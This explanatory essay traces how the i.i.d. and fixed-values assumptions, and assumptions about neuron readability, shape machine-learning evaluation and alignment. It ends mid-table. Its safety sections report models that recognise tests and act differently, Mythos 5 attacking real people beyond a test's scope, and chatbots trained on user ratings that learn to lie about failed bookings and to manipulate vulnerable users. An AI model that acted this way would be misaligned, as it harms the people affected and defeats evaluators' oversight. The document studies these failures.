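Statisticians assumed independence long before machine learning existed. Their standard model of repeated measurements included both independence and the normal distribution, but Lehmann reports that independence received much less attention. It often seemed obvious, since one measurement has no direct influence on the next. But Karl Pearson had shown in 1897 and 1902, partly with his own measurements, that a common factor can make observations dependent.

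In his 1959 chapter on departures from normality, Henry Scheffé warned that correlated data can very seriously harm inferences about averages. A test error is an average, so this warning applies to machine learning. Statisticians had developed methods that don't assume a normal distribution, but those methods don't help when data are dependent.

In 1988 William Kruskal asked why statisticians still assumed independence so casually. He blamed ignorance in part, but mostly "seductive simplicity". The probability that several independent events all happen is the product of their separate probabilities, which keeps the formulas short. The economist Tjalling Koopmans had questioned the assumption of an unchanging source in 1937, writing that few economic variables could reasonably count as draws from a stable distribution, and that the relations between them shift as institutions and technology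 change.

The founders of learning theory stated the assumption openly and proved a great deal with it. In 1971 Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis showed that a guarantee like Hoeffding's can hold for every rule in a class at once, even if the class is infinite. It holds if the number of ways the rules can label a sample grows slowly enough as the sample gets larger.

Leslie Valiant's *A Theory of the Learnable* (1984) defined successful learning in similar terms. A learner receives examples from an unknown distribution and must, with high probability, return a rule that makes few mistakes on further examples from that distribution. The distribution has to stay the same during learning and afterwards, though the theory looks almost free of assumptions because the distribution can be anything.

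Researchers can rarely collect test data from the future, so they usually gather one data set, shuffle it and set part of it aside for testing. Shuffling makes the two parts alike however the researcher gathered the data, so a random split can't reveal any difference between the data set and the conditions in which the program will be used. A program can therefore score well on such a test and still fail in a new setting, such as a rural clinic.

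Researchers had good reasons to adopt the random split. It is easy to make, and their results are directly comparable if they all use the same one. Recht and colleagues write that essentially all empirical evaluation in machine learning relies on inferring good performance on future examples from a low test error.

### Rebuilding the test sets

Antonio Torralba and Alexei Efros showed in 2011 how much well-known image collections differed. They trained a program to identify which of 12 collections a picture came from, and it was right 39% of the time, compared with 8% for guessing. If the collections had been fair samples of the same visual world, the program could not have done better than guessing. Programs trained to recognise objects in one collection also tended to do worse on the others.

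That study compared collections that different people had built for different purposes, so some loss of accuracy was to be expected. Recht and colleagues ran a stricter test by trying to draw a second sample from the same source. They chose CIFAR-10, which has small pictures in ten categories, and ImageNet, which has larger photographs in a thousand. Researchers had competed on both benchmarks for almost a decade.

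To rebuild the ImageNet test set, the researchers searched Flickr for pictures uploaded around the same time as the originals. They then paid online workers to pick the ones that showed the right object, using instructions similar to the original ones. For CIFAR-10, two of the researchers did the labelling that students had done for the original dataset. The new test sets had 10,000 pictures for ImageNet and 2,000 for CIFAR-10.

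Every model tested did worse on the new pictures. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10. The best ImageNet model dropped from 83% to 72%. ImageNet competitions counted an answer as correct if any of five guesses was right, and by that measure the loss was equal to about five years of progress.

The drops were too large to be explained by chance. The newest programs also tended to lose less accuracy than older ones. If the cause had been overfitting to the test set, they should have lost the most, because they came after years of tuning on the same pictures. On ImageNet, each extra point of accuracy on the old test came with about 1.1 extra points on the new one, and on CIFAR-10 with about 1.7. The ranking of the programs hardly changed. For example, AlexNet, from 2012, was 64th on both the old and new ImageNet tests.

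Recht and colleagues concluded that the new pictures were probably harder, even though the team had tried to match them to the old ones. To check how much the selection mattered, they built three versions of the new ImageNet test from the same pool of photographs, varying how many workers had to agree that a picture showed the right object.

| Rule for choosing pictures | Average share of workers who approved | Average change in accuracy |
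|---|---|---|
| Match the approval rates of the original test | 73% | −11.8 points |
| At least 70% approval | 85% | −3.2 points |
| Highest approval in each category | 93% | +2.1 points |

All the pictures had correct labels, and the original test set's approval rate was 71%. A choice that most readers would skip in an appendix therefore changed accuracy by 14 points, about the gap between the best and worst convolutional networks tested, excluding AlexNet and a few networks designed to match it. The pictures that were harder for the networks were apparently not much harder for people, whose average accuracy hardly changed in a small experiment on CIFAR-10.

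In 2020 Logan Engstrom and colleagues found a flaw in the matching. About ten workers judged each new picture, so the measured approval rates were noisy. If seven out of ten workers approved a picture from an unsorted pool, its true approval rate was probably somewhat below 70%. Matching the measured rates therefore produced a harder test than the original. After they corrected for this, only about 3.6 points of the average 11.7-point drop remained unexplained.

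This weakens the original conclusion about how fragile the programs were. It also gives more reason not to assume that data come from the same source, since a careful team tried to copy a source and failed because of a subtle statistical error.

Developers who put a program to use usually face larger changes. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) is a benchmark of shifts that occur in practice, in which the test data come from different hospitals, wildlife cameras, countries or years than the training data. Accuracy fell substantially on the shifted data. John Miller and colleagues found in 2021 that for many such shifts, programs that did better on the old data also did better on the new data, much as Recht and colleagues had found, but that for some shifts this did not hold. Developers can therefore often use a leaderboard based on random splits to choose the better program, but it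 is a poor guide to how well that program will perform in use.

### Leakage between training and test data

Random splits can also mislead when the world doesn't change. Suppose each patient has five X-rays and the developer splits the X-rays at random. Most patients will then have X-rays in both the training and test sets, and the program can score well by recognising a patient's ribs instead of the disease. This is data leakage, in which a program benefits during testing from information it wouldn't have in use. Leakage makes the score too high, whereas the grouped X-rays from 100 hospitals made it noisy.

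In *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2022) collected 20 reviews of fields that had adopted machine learning as a scientific tool. The reviews found errors in 17 fields, affecting 329 papers in total. One review found problems in 27 of 71 medical papers, another in 53 of 100 neuropsychiatry papers, and others in all 62 radiology papers and all 30 computer security papers they examined. People tend to review a literature for errors when they already suspect some, so these figures don't estimate how common leakage is across science.

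Kapoor and Narayanan distinguish eight types of leakage. Four come from failing to keep training and test data apart, for example by leaving duplicates in both or having no separate test set. A fifth comes from using an input that reveals the answer, such as a prescription for blood-pressure drugs when predicting high blood pressure. In the other three, the test set doesn't match the question being studied, because it includes cases that predate some of the training data, contains cases related to those in training, or covers an unrepresentative part of the population.

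Some of these are beginners' mistakes, but others are easy to make. For example, if a researcher fills in missing values with averages from the whole data set before splitting it, the test cases influence the training cases, and the final paper may show no sign of the error.

Kapoor and Narayanan then reanalysed studies that predict civil wars. Complex machine learning models were thought to do this far better than logistic regression, a much older statistical method. Every paper that reported a clear advantage for the complex models failed to reproduce because of leakage. Once the errors were corrected, the complex models did not perform meaningfully better than logistic regression. Readers could not have found any of the errors from the papers alone, but Kapoor and Narayanan argue that a checklist would have exposed them.

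In this case, the i.i.d. assumption had hidden a false scientific result. The remedy was to keep the assumption but split the data so that it was closer to true, with related cases kept together and the test data taken from later years than the training data.

### What random splits got right

Years of competition on ImageNet and CIFAR-10 didn't produce programs that were good at those test sets and little else, although critics of benchmarks had often predicted this kind of result. Recht and colleagues suggest two reasons. Researchers mostly kept a new program only if it clearly beat the old one, which limited how much they could learn about the test set's quirks. The programs also resembled one another, so researchers may have tried few that were truly different. The evidence doesn't favour either explanation, and it can't rule out overfitting that affected every program about equally.

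A shared random split also made it easier for researchers to settle arguments. Two groups with different test sets can't tell whether a 3-point gap comes from their programs or their pictures. As the table of approval rates shows, the pictures alone can easily make a larger difference.

Some learning theory does without the i.i.d. assumption. Theorists have studied what a learner can achieve when its data come from any random process, including processes with drift and long-lasting dependence. Some of these processes are impossible for any learner. But theorists have proved that one learning rule succeeds on every process where success is possible, provided that it can keep adapting to new inputs as they arrive, even without the right answers for them.

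Success here means a low average error in the long run. The theorem gives no equivalent of Hoeffding's bound, so a hospital could not use it to calculate how far to trust a test on 10,000 X-rays. Researchers would lose the ability to make such calculations if they dropped the i.i.d. assumption altogether.

### Safety tests as samples of behaviour in use

Developers test chatbots and AI agents for harmful behaviour before releasing them, and usually take a low rate of misbehaviour in the tests as evidence of a low rate in use. This is the same inference as from the test X-rays to future patients, but with an additional weakness, because a language model may recognise a test and behave differently because of it.

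Suppose an agent misbehaves in 5% of the tasks it treats as real and in none that it recognises as tests. If it recognises 80% of the tests, the measured rate is 0.2 × 5% = 1%. Running ten times as many tests would make this estimate more precise without bringing it any closer to 5%.

Models do recognise tests. Fortune (2025) reported that evaluators found Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 voiced a suspicion of being tested in about 13% of transcripts from an automated assessment, especially when the scenario was strange. Anthropic said this did not undermine its view that the model was safe, but called it an urgent sign that its scenarios needed to be more realistic.

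A model may voice awareness of being tested less often without being less aware of it. The evaluation company Apollo Research found that an early version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 voiced awareness of an alignment test in 43% of samples, while its successor, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in only 16%. Forkast reports that Apollo warned that the newer model might be less aware of being tested or might only show it less. OpenAI has also warned that "metagaming", its term for a model's reasoning about oversight or grading that lies outside the scenario itself, may not stay visible in what the model writes.

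By September 2026 the problem affected how evaluators interpreted results. Transformer reported that when Apollo tested GPT-6 Astra, it concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also states that the absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings. GPT-6.2 Astra followed two months later. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a review of OpenAI's system card, Mowshowitz (2026) writes that the new model performed about as well as its predecessor on most alignment tests but showed more signs of detecting that it was being tested. Mowshowitz expects tests to become more misleading over time, and so considers equal scores a step backwards.

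The most detailed study, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), followed an accident in July 2026, when the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, was testing the hacking skills of Anthropic's Mythos 5 with internet access. The model was supposed to attack only a simulated network, but the study reports that it went beyond the test's scope in nine of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. In the worst case, it tried to slip malicious code into a stranger's software project and referred to the people it was targeting as "personas".

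Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed that case in a simulation. They edited the model's summary of its own earlier work, adding more and more evidence that the project's maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. After about four edits, the model more often than not answered, when asked directly, that the attack would do harm and was out of scope. Even after 16 edits, it continued the attack in every run they observed. Five of the six other models tested also often attacked in situations where, if asked, they said that an attack would harm real people.

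A questionnaire would therefore have badly misrepresented these models. Their answers to direct questions and their actions during a long task come from different distributions, so a sample of either is weak evidence about the other.

Järviniemi and colleagues also built 100 simulated hacking exercises and recorded how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. When a model stopped before that point, they examined its written reasoning for why.

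| Model | Attempted delivery | Main reason for stopping |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | practical obstacles |

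Two of the models have a rate of zero, but the zeros don't mean the same thing. GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because the attack was difficult, so its rate could easily be higher where attacks are easier.

Anthropic's models after Mythos 5 did much better than it did, but Järviniemi and colleagues say they cannot confidently attribute the improvement to alignment, because the newer models may simply be better at spotting the test. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in only 2% of its runs, while the newer models did so far more often. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about the explanation.

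In the ImageNet case, the harder pictures lowered every program's accuracy by a similar amount, so the ranking stayed the same although the scores fell. But if models differ in how readily they recognise a safety test, the test may rank them in the wrong order, because a model with a low score for unsafe behaviour could be safer than its rivals or only better at recognising the test.

Recognising a simulation can also raise the measured rate, since a model may reason that nobody will get hurt. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of its runs that its tool results were fabricated, so its 32% rate may overstate what it would do in a real exercise. But discounting such results is risky, because Mythos 5 wrongly described a real person as simulated, often on poor grounds. For example, it often inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding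 assistant, which many human programmers also use.

Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend treating misbehaviour as important evidence even when the model's output describes its surroundings as simulated. This seems right, since some models also produce such descriptions in ordinary use. Good behaviour in a test that the model has detected deserves much less weight.

Safety tests also produce grouped data. A rate of 0.3% is impossible with one run of each of 100 exercises, so Mythos 5.1 must have attempted at least some of them several times. Repeated runs of one exercise are likely to have similar results, just as X-rays from one hospital are likely to look similar, and treating them as independent makes the error bars too narrow. UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work* includes HiBayES, a statistical tool the institute has released for evaluation data grouped in this way.

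Even error bars of the right width describe a model's performance only on the tests, not in use. The direct way to make a test resemble use is to build it from records of use. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra card includes a forecast made this way, based on simulating the internal traffic of its coding agent, Codex. How well such a forecast works depends on whether the model can distinguish simulated traffic from real traffic.

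## The assumption that human values stay fixed

Just as the i.i.d. assumption treats the source of the data as fixed, most methods for learning what people want treat those wants as fixed. They assume that a person will want the same things when the system acts for her as when it learned about her, and that the system's actions won't change what she wants. A program that reads X-rays cannot change the disease it looks for, but an assistant that talks to someone every day may well change what she wants.

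### From economics to assistance games

Economists assumed fixed tastes long before AI researchers did. The law of diminishing marginal utility holds that each further helping of something adds less satisfaction than the last. Many music lovers seem to be an exception, because they enjoy good music more the more they hear. Alfred Marshall replied in his economics textbook that the law allows no time for a person's tastes to change, which limits the assumption of fixed tastes to short periods.

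Stigler and Becker (1977), in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, made the much bolder proposal that economists treat tastes as stable over time and similar from person to person. On their account, a music lover's taste for music appreciation never changes. She produces that appreciation from her time and her skill as a listener. Listening builds the skill, so an hour of music yields more appreciation than it used to, and she chooses to listen more. With heroin, each dose instead reduces the user's capacity for future euphoria, so he may take more and more while enjoying it less.

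Stigler and Becker admitted that nobody could prove the assumption directly and asked readers to judge it by its results. Assuming fixed tastes was a reasonable research strategy, because an economist who can attribute any puzzling change to tastes has little reason to look for a change in prices or incomes. But the assumption was very hard to refute, because one can describe almost any change in behaviour as a change in some hidden stock of skill or experience. In *Accounting for Tastes*, Becker (1996) extended the idea to stocks of personal and social capital, and used them to analyse advertising, peer pressure and habits.

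Whether people's tastes or their skills have changed may not matter to an economist who only wants to predict what they buy. It matters to someone designing an assistant, because the assistant can strengthen or weaken those tastes and skills, and the designer has to decide whether it should.

Alignment researchers wrote fixed values into a formal definition in 2016. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, wanted a robot that fetches coffee for a person who likes it, not one that learns to like coffee itself. They described the situation as a game, now often called an assistance game:

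1. Chance draws a starting situation and a parameter θ, which sets the human's reward function.
2. The human observes θ and the robot does not.
3. Both act, watch each other's actions and receive the same reward, which is the human's.
4. The robot uses the human's actions to improve its estimate of θ, and the last two steps repeat.

The definition makes θ a "static" parameter, so it keeps the same value throughout the game. This keeps the mathematics manageable. Since θ is the only thing the human knows and the robot doesn't, the robot can play optimally by tracking the current situation and its beliefs about θ. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that the game then reduces to a single-decision-maker problem, which is exponentially easier than the general two-player problem. If θ could change, the designer would also need a model of how it changes.

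Later work kept the single θ. *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (2017) describes the robot's task as inferring one objective that only the human knows. In *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues found a much faster way to solve the game, which also let them drop the assumption that the human is rational, but they still had the robot learn one set of reward parameters. RLHF also assumes fixed values, though less visibly, since a standard reward model gives an answer the same score no matter when someone reads it.

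### What breaks when values can change

In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) worked out what happens when human values can change. In one of their examples, Alice has health problems and tells her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. "What Alice wants" could now mean either of two incompatible preferences. The problem resembles disagreement between raters at a single point in time, except that the assistant can influence which preferences Alice ends up with.

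Reinforcement learning researchers usually describe a task as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of situations, a set of actions, a rule for how actions change the situation, and one reward function. Carroll and colleagues replace the one reward function with a family of them, one for each possible θ, and let the system's actions change θ as well as the situation s:

(s, θ) at the next step depend on (s, θ) and the action at this step

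Carroll and colleagues call this a dynamic-reward Markov decision process. Here θ includes anything about the person that affects her judgement, such as her tastes, beliefs and mood. The same event can score differently under each θ. If one policy is best under every θ the person could come to have, the designer can use it. Otherwise Carroll and colleagues call the process normatively ambiguous, because someone has to decide which θ to judge policies by.

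Suppose an app shows a user ten items, each either news or outrage. At first she values news at 1 and outrage at 0. After she sees one outrage item, she values news at 0 and outrage at 3 from then on.

| The app shows | Score by her values at each step | Score by her original values | Score by her changed values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only news | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Only outrage | 27 | 0 | 30 |

In the first column, the first outrage item earns 0 because she has not changed yet, and the other nine earn 3 each. The app that shows only outrage is either nearly three times as good as the other app or worthless to her, depending on which values the designer uses.

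The numbers are not enough to determine which values to use. If the second kind of item were opera instead of outrage, the table would be the same, but many people would be glad that the app had taught them to enjoy it. Carroll and colleagues make this point using the example of Bob, whom a system can turn into a conspiracy theorist. They note that the same mathematics can describe a different story in which the influence seems desirable.

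A designer might try to keep a single reward function by treating θ as part of the situation, much as Stigler and Becker treated experience as capital. Carroll and colleagues argue that this either leaves the choice open or makes it without argument. The most natural such function scores each item by the user's values at that moment, which gives the first column and favours outrage.

### How ordinary training can reward influence

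Recommender systems that learn by reinforcement are usually trained to maximise clicks or viewing time. Each click reflects the user's values at the moment she clicks, so the total corresponds to the first column. Such a system can learn to change its users without being programmed to do so. If outrage today leads to more clicks tomorrow, training favours outrage, as it favours anything else that raises the total.

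A developer could try to solve the problem by freezing the values, learning the user's reward function once at the start and optimising that. In the example, the app would show only news if it learned her values before they changed. If it learned them afterwards, it would show only outrage, even if she later recovered. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. They describe a therapy chatbot that learns from a patient who currently approves of his own unhealthy patterns of thought, and so encourages patterns he might otherwise have come to question.

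Optimizing a fixed reward function can even push a person away from the values it records. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although the life would make him miserable. An assistant that serves his original ambition urges him to become a poet and keeps him in that life as he comes to hate it.

Carroll and colleagues liken standard RLHF for chatbots to a third rule, which scores everything by the person's final values. A rater compares answers after reading them, so if an answer has changed her mind, she judges it by her new views. In the news example, this rule favours outrage even if the app shows only one item, because the user rates outrage 3 after seeing it and would have rated news 1. Carroll and colleagues suggest that this helps explain why RLHF can produce flattery, an authoritative tone or the omission of awkward facts.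 They acknowledge that the comparison is loose, because matching any real training method to one of these rules requires several simplifications.

### The planning horizon

The planning horizon is the number of steps over which a system adds up reward. Researchers had disagreed about whether a short or long horizon is safer. Carroll and colleagues show that each side was right in some cases, because the horizon has three separate effects.

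A longer horizon makes slower kinds of influence possible. A system that looks only two steps ahead can't learn a plan that takes twenty.

It also gives influence more time to pay off. With a horizon of one step, the app earns 1 from news and 0 from outrage, so it shows news. With two steps, outrage wins by 3 to 2. Now suppose it takes n outrage items, instead of one, to change the user. Over H steps, outrage earns 3(H − n) and news earns H, so outrage wins if

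3(H − n) > H, or H > 1.5n

An app with a horizon of ten steps would therefore still change its user if that took six items (12 against 10), but not if it took seven (9 against 10). Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of this result. Suppose a system can permanently change a person's values and can then earn a higher average reward per step than it could without the change. If each step is scored by the person's values at that step, a long enough horizon always makes the change worthwhile.

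The third effect works in the opposite direction, because a longer horizon can also reveal the costs of influence, so no horizon is safe for every kind of influence. Clickbait gets clicks now but later makes users trust the recommendations less. A system that optimises only one step ahead will keep showing clickbait indefinitely, while one with a longer horizon will avoid it. This was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons.

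### Eight rules for whose values count

Carroll and colleagues then compared eight rules a designer might adopt. To decide whether a system influences someone, they ask how her values would have developed if the system had done nothing. In the last column, we assume that the user would have kept her original values without the app, and that seeing nothing is worth 0 to her before and after the change.

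| Rule | Which values count | Main weakness | Choice in the news example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Hers at each step | Rewards making people easier to please | Outrage |
| Final reward | Hers at the end | Ignores everything she wanted before | Outrage |
| Initial reward | Hers at the start | Lock-in, or a life she comes to hate | News |
| Natural shifts | Those she would have had without the system | Cannot help her improve on them, and may still influence her | News |
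| Constrained real-time | Hers at each step, but the system may not alter how they develop | Often allows little except doing nothing | News |
| Myopic | Hers now, looking one step ahead | Clickbait, and a less capable system | News |
| Privileged reward | One set that the designer declares correct | Somebody has to choose the set | Depends on the set |
| ParetoUD | All those she could come to have | Often allows only doing nothing | Either |

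The last rule is their own proposal. UD stands for unambiguous desirability: the system must be at least as good as no system under every set of values the person could have. Among the policies that pass, the designer picks one that cannot be improved under one set of values without making it worse under another. In Bob's case, only inaction passes because his original values assign −100 to any exposure to conspiracies.

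The rule can also be too lenient. In the news example, showing her only outrage passes the rule, because under her original values it scores 0, the same as seeing nothing. The rule doesn't count missing the ten news items she could have seen instead as a loss. Even if she had originally disliked outrage, at −1 per item, showing her five news items and five outrage items would still pass, because the total under her original values would be 5 − 5 = 0.

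Alignment theorists have long hoped that a system could serve what people would want if they knew more and thought faster, and the privileged rule includes this idea. Nobody can observe a person in that state, so the designer has to guess what they would want. Carroll and colleagues doubt that each person has one correct set of values, and conclude that every rule they examined either leads to undesirable influence in some cases or is too cautious to be useful.

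This conclusion rests on toy examples, which show that each rule can fail but not how often it would. The analysis also assumes that the designer knows how people's values respond to the system and can say what "doing nothing" means. Carroll and colleagues are still cautiously optimistic, because even without a theory of how to do it, people manage to help friends whose values change.

They also leave open what counts as a change of values. Someone who has just eaten breakfast and refuses a second one has the same tastes as before. Someone who supports a tax until she learns what it costs may have changed her beliefs but not her values. Most of the available experiments measure opinions or ratings, so they do not distinguish these cases from a change of values.

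### Training on users' approval

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested whether training produces such strategies in practice. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot that its developer had already trained to be safe, and repeatedly trained it on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. Other language models played these users in four kinds of conversation.

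In the first kind, users wanted encouragement for harmful habits, and the chatbot learned to give it. In the second, the ticket-booking tool failed, and the chatbot learned to report that the booking had succeeded. In the third, users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. The chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks, because users who went ahead enjoyed it at first and gave higher ratings. In the fourth, the chatbot learned to agree with users' political views, however extreme. The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. It also appeared in Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters.

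Williams and colleagues then made only 2% of the users in the first setting respond well to harmful encouragement, and gave those users descriptions that suggested they were gullible or dependent. The chatbot learned to recognise them and encourage their habits, while giving everyone else sensible advice. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language did not detect the difference.

Two remedies had limited success. Using ordinary safety examples for up to 75% of the training data improved scores on the standard tests but barely reduced the harmful behaviour. Having another language model remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped. But in the booking task, the chatbot then stopped lying about bookings and started talking users out of travelling, which was harder for the filter to detect.

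These results are strong evidence that training on approval can reward bad ways of getting it, but weaker evidence about changing values. The users with harmful habits already wanted encouragement, and the failed bookings involved deceiving users who still wanted their tickets. Only the third setting, which Williams and colleagues call unrealistic, depended on changing what a user did and how she felt about it later. None of the experiments involved real people, though Williams and colleagues cite a study by Wen and colleagues in which RLHF taught language models to mislead human raters about whether answers were correct.

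### How far AI can move real people

Williams and colleagues had to simulate whether people change, but other researchers have tested this in experiments with real people. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), British participants rated their agreement with political statements before and after talking to a chatbot that researchers had told to persuade them. A conversation with GPT-4o moved opinions 2.94 percentage points (41%) further than a written message from the same model, which implies a shift of about 10 points for the conversation and 7 for the message. Between 36% and 42% of the conversation's effect remained a month later.

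In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) later compared AI with skilled human persuaders across 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The experts included elite debaters, who chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for bonuses of up to £1,000. The debaters moved opinions by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, relative to a control group that chatted about a neutral topic. The AI systems moved opinions 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

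The advantage seems to come from how much information the AI provides. An unrestricted AI made about 37 factual claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to messages of human length at human speed, it made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching.

Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again five to ten months later. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. An influence that fades is less worrying if the conversation happens only once. But Bob also returns to his old values whenever the system leaves him alone, and the system still does better by influencing him at every step. A chatbot that someone uses daily can renew an effect before it fades.

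AI can also change what people do. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found that talking to a persuasive chatbot raised the share of people who signed a real petition by more than 10 percentage points. The conversations that changed attitudes most were not the ones that changed behaviour most, so measuring opinions can miss AI's influence on actions.

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, tested something close to Bob's case. They asked 3,996 Americans to discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a language model told to argue for or against it. The models could substantially raise belief as well as lower it, and people who heard the case for the conspiracy trusted AI more afterwards than those who heard the case against it. But a later correction could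 undo the rise in belief. An instruction to use only accurate information made the models much worse at promoting conspiracies, and GPT-5.2 almost always refused to promote them.

In all these experiments, researchers recruited people for a conversation that was meant to persuade them. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens in ordinary use. They built their own chatbot service and paid people to use it for four weeks, so that they would get used to it. They then divided 3,160 of them at random into three groups for another eight weeks:

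1. One group's chatbot had secret instructions to argue against the user's opinion of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into the conversation.
2. A second group used the ordinary chatbot.
3. A third group also used the ordinary chatbot, but had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

The secret instructions moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, barely distinguishable from zero, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. If the question had been a vote, the secret instructions would have shifted it by an estimated 1 percentage point, which could easily be due to chance, and the open conversation by an estimated 21 points.

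One reason is that the subject seldom came up. The chatbot mentioned basic income in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the group never saw it mentioned, even though the researchers had added features to encourage talk about the economy. This can't be the whole explanation, because the estimated effect on people who received the argument was still only 0.068. A passing remark probably persuades people much less than a whole conversation. Users also rated the secretly persuasive chatbot as slightly more biased and were less willing to recommend it.

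This is the best evidence so far about covert persuasion in everyday use, and it fits the argument in Tadepalli's *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (2026) that the large effects found in studies have not shown up in the real world. But Velez and colleagues chose one opinion in advance and told the chatbot to push people away from it, whereas training on approval does not specify a direction. It can reward whatever change in a user is easiest to produce and raises her ratings, and that change may have nothing to do with politics.

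None of these studies shows a system that learned from ordinary training to change real users' values to earn more reward. Williams and colleagues showed that models can learn to manipulate users through training, but the users were simulated. In the persuasion experiments, models changed real people's opinions, but the researchers had instructed the models to do so.

### Three replies

Developers could argue that most chatbots train on single replies, so they have little opportunity to cultivate a user over months. Such training does rule out some slow strategies, but the harmful behaviour that Williams and colleagues found needed only one or two steps. It did not become much worse when they tried horizons of up to ten steps, which they attribute to unstable training rather than to long horizons being safe. Better methods for training over long conversations would further weaken the developers'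 argument.

Another reply is that people often want to change. Someone who hires a language teacher or a therapist hopes to change, and a rule against all influence would make both jobs impossible. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, usefully distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which bypasses their judgement by deceiving them.

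People may not be able to enforce this line themselves. Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no correlation between how many of a persuader's claims were false and whether listeners felt the persuader had made things up. Costello and colleagues' instruction to be accurate suggests that developers can enforce part of it. But accuracy is not a complete test, because a chatbot could still influence someone by choosing which true things to mention.

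In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) reject the question of whose preferences to satisfy. They argue that people construct preferences from values and reasons, often differently in different situations, so a record of preferences at any one time is a poor guide to what a general-purpose assistant should do. They would instead hold an AI system to the standards of its role, as we do with a doctor or an editor. A good editor, for example, would not fill a newspaper with outrage just because readers had come to like it. The people an AI system affects would negotiate the standards for its role.

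This deals well with the news app, and with the booking assistant, since lying about a ticket is bad assistance however the customer rates it. It also allows a teacher to change a pupil. But a role doesn't settle every case. Alice's assistant must either hold her to her earlier instruction or obey the new one, and good human assistants might disagree about which. Standards also change, and AI systems that can persuade voters can presumably influence the people who negotiate those standards. Carroll and colleagues note that their model would apply to a society's changing preferences in much the same way as to one person's.

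A developer would also still have to train the system to follow the standards. Williams and colleagues tried an early version of this, a filter that judged conversations against a written list of principles instead of the user's rating. Neither it nor the other filters they tried reliably removed the harmful behaviour.

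## The assumption that single neurons cannot be read

A model that recognises a safety test may behave differently in it, so some researchers study the model's internal computations as well as its behaviour, an approach called mechanistic interpretability. They have to choose which parts of a network to study, and for several years most of them assumed that single neurons were the wrong parts because each one mixed unrelated concepts. In late 2026 researchers at two companies reported that most neurons are readable, but this is still disputed.

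### More features than neurons

A neuron takes in many numbers and computes one, its activation. Interpretability researchers use the word "feature" for a property of the input that a network might detect, such as a dog's snout in a photograph. Some neurons respond to one feature, but others respond to several unrelated ones. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata recalls the most famous example, a neuron in an image network that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

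Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) traces the concept in machine learning to a paper by Nguyen and colleagues, and notes that neuroscientists usually call it mixed selectivity. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network stores more features than it has neurons, so it has to spread each feature over several neurons and use each neuron for several features.

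Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed that this can happen. They trained tiny networks to compress five features into two numbers and then recover all five. The two numbers are the coordinates of a point in a plane, and each feature is a direction in that plane. The result depended on how often the features occurred:

- When the features were nearly always present, the network gave the two most important ones directions at right angles and dropped the other three.
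- When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four of them as two pairs of opposite directions.
- When each was absent 90% of the time, it stored all five, pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

A simplified version of the pentagon shows how this works and its drawback. The corners are labelled A to E in order, and each arrow has a length of 1. The network checks for a feature by measuring how far the point lies in that feature's direction.

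| Features present | Reading for A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A only | 1.00 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
| A and C | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.19 | −0.50 | −0.50 |

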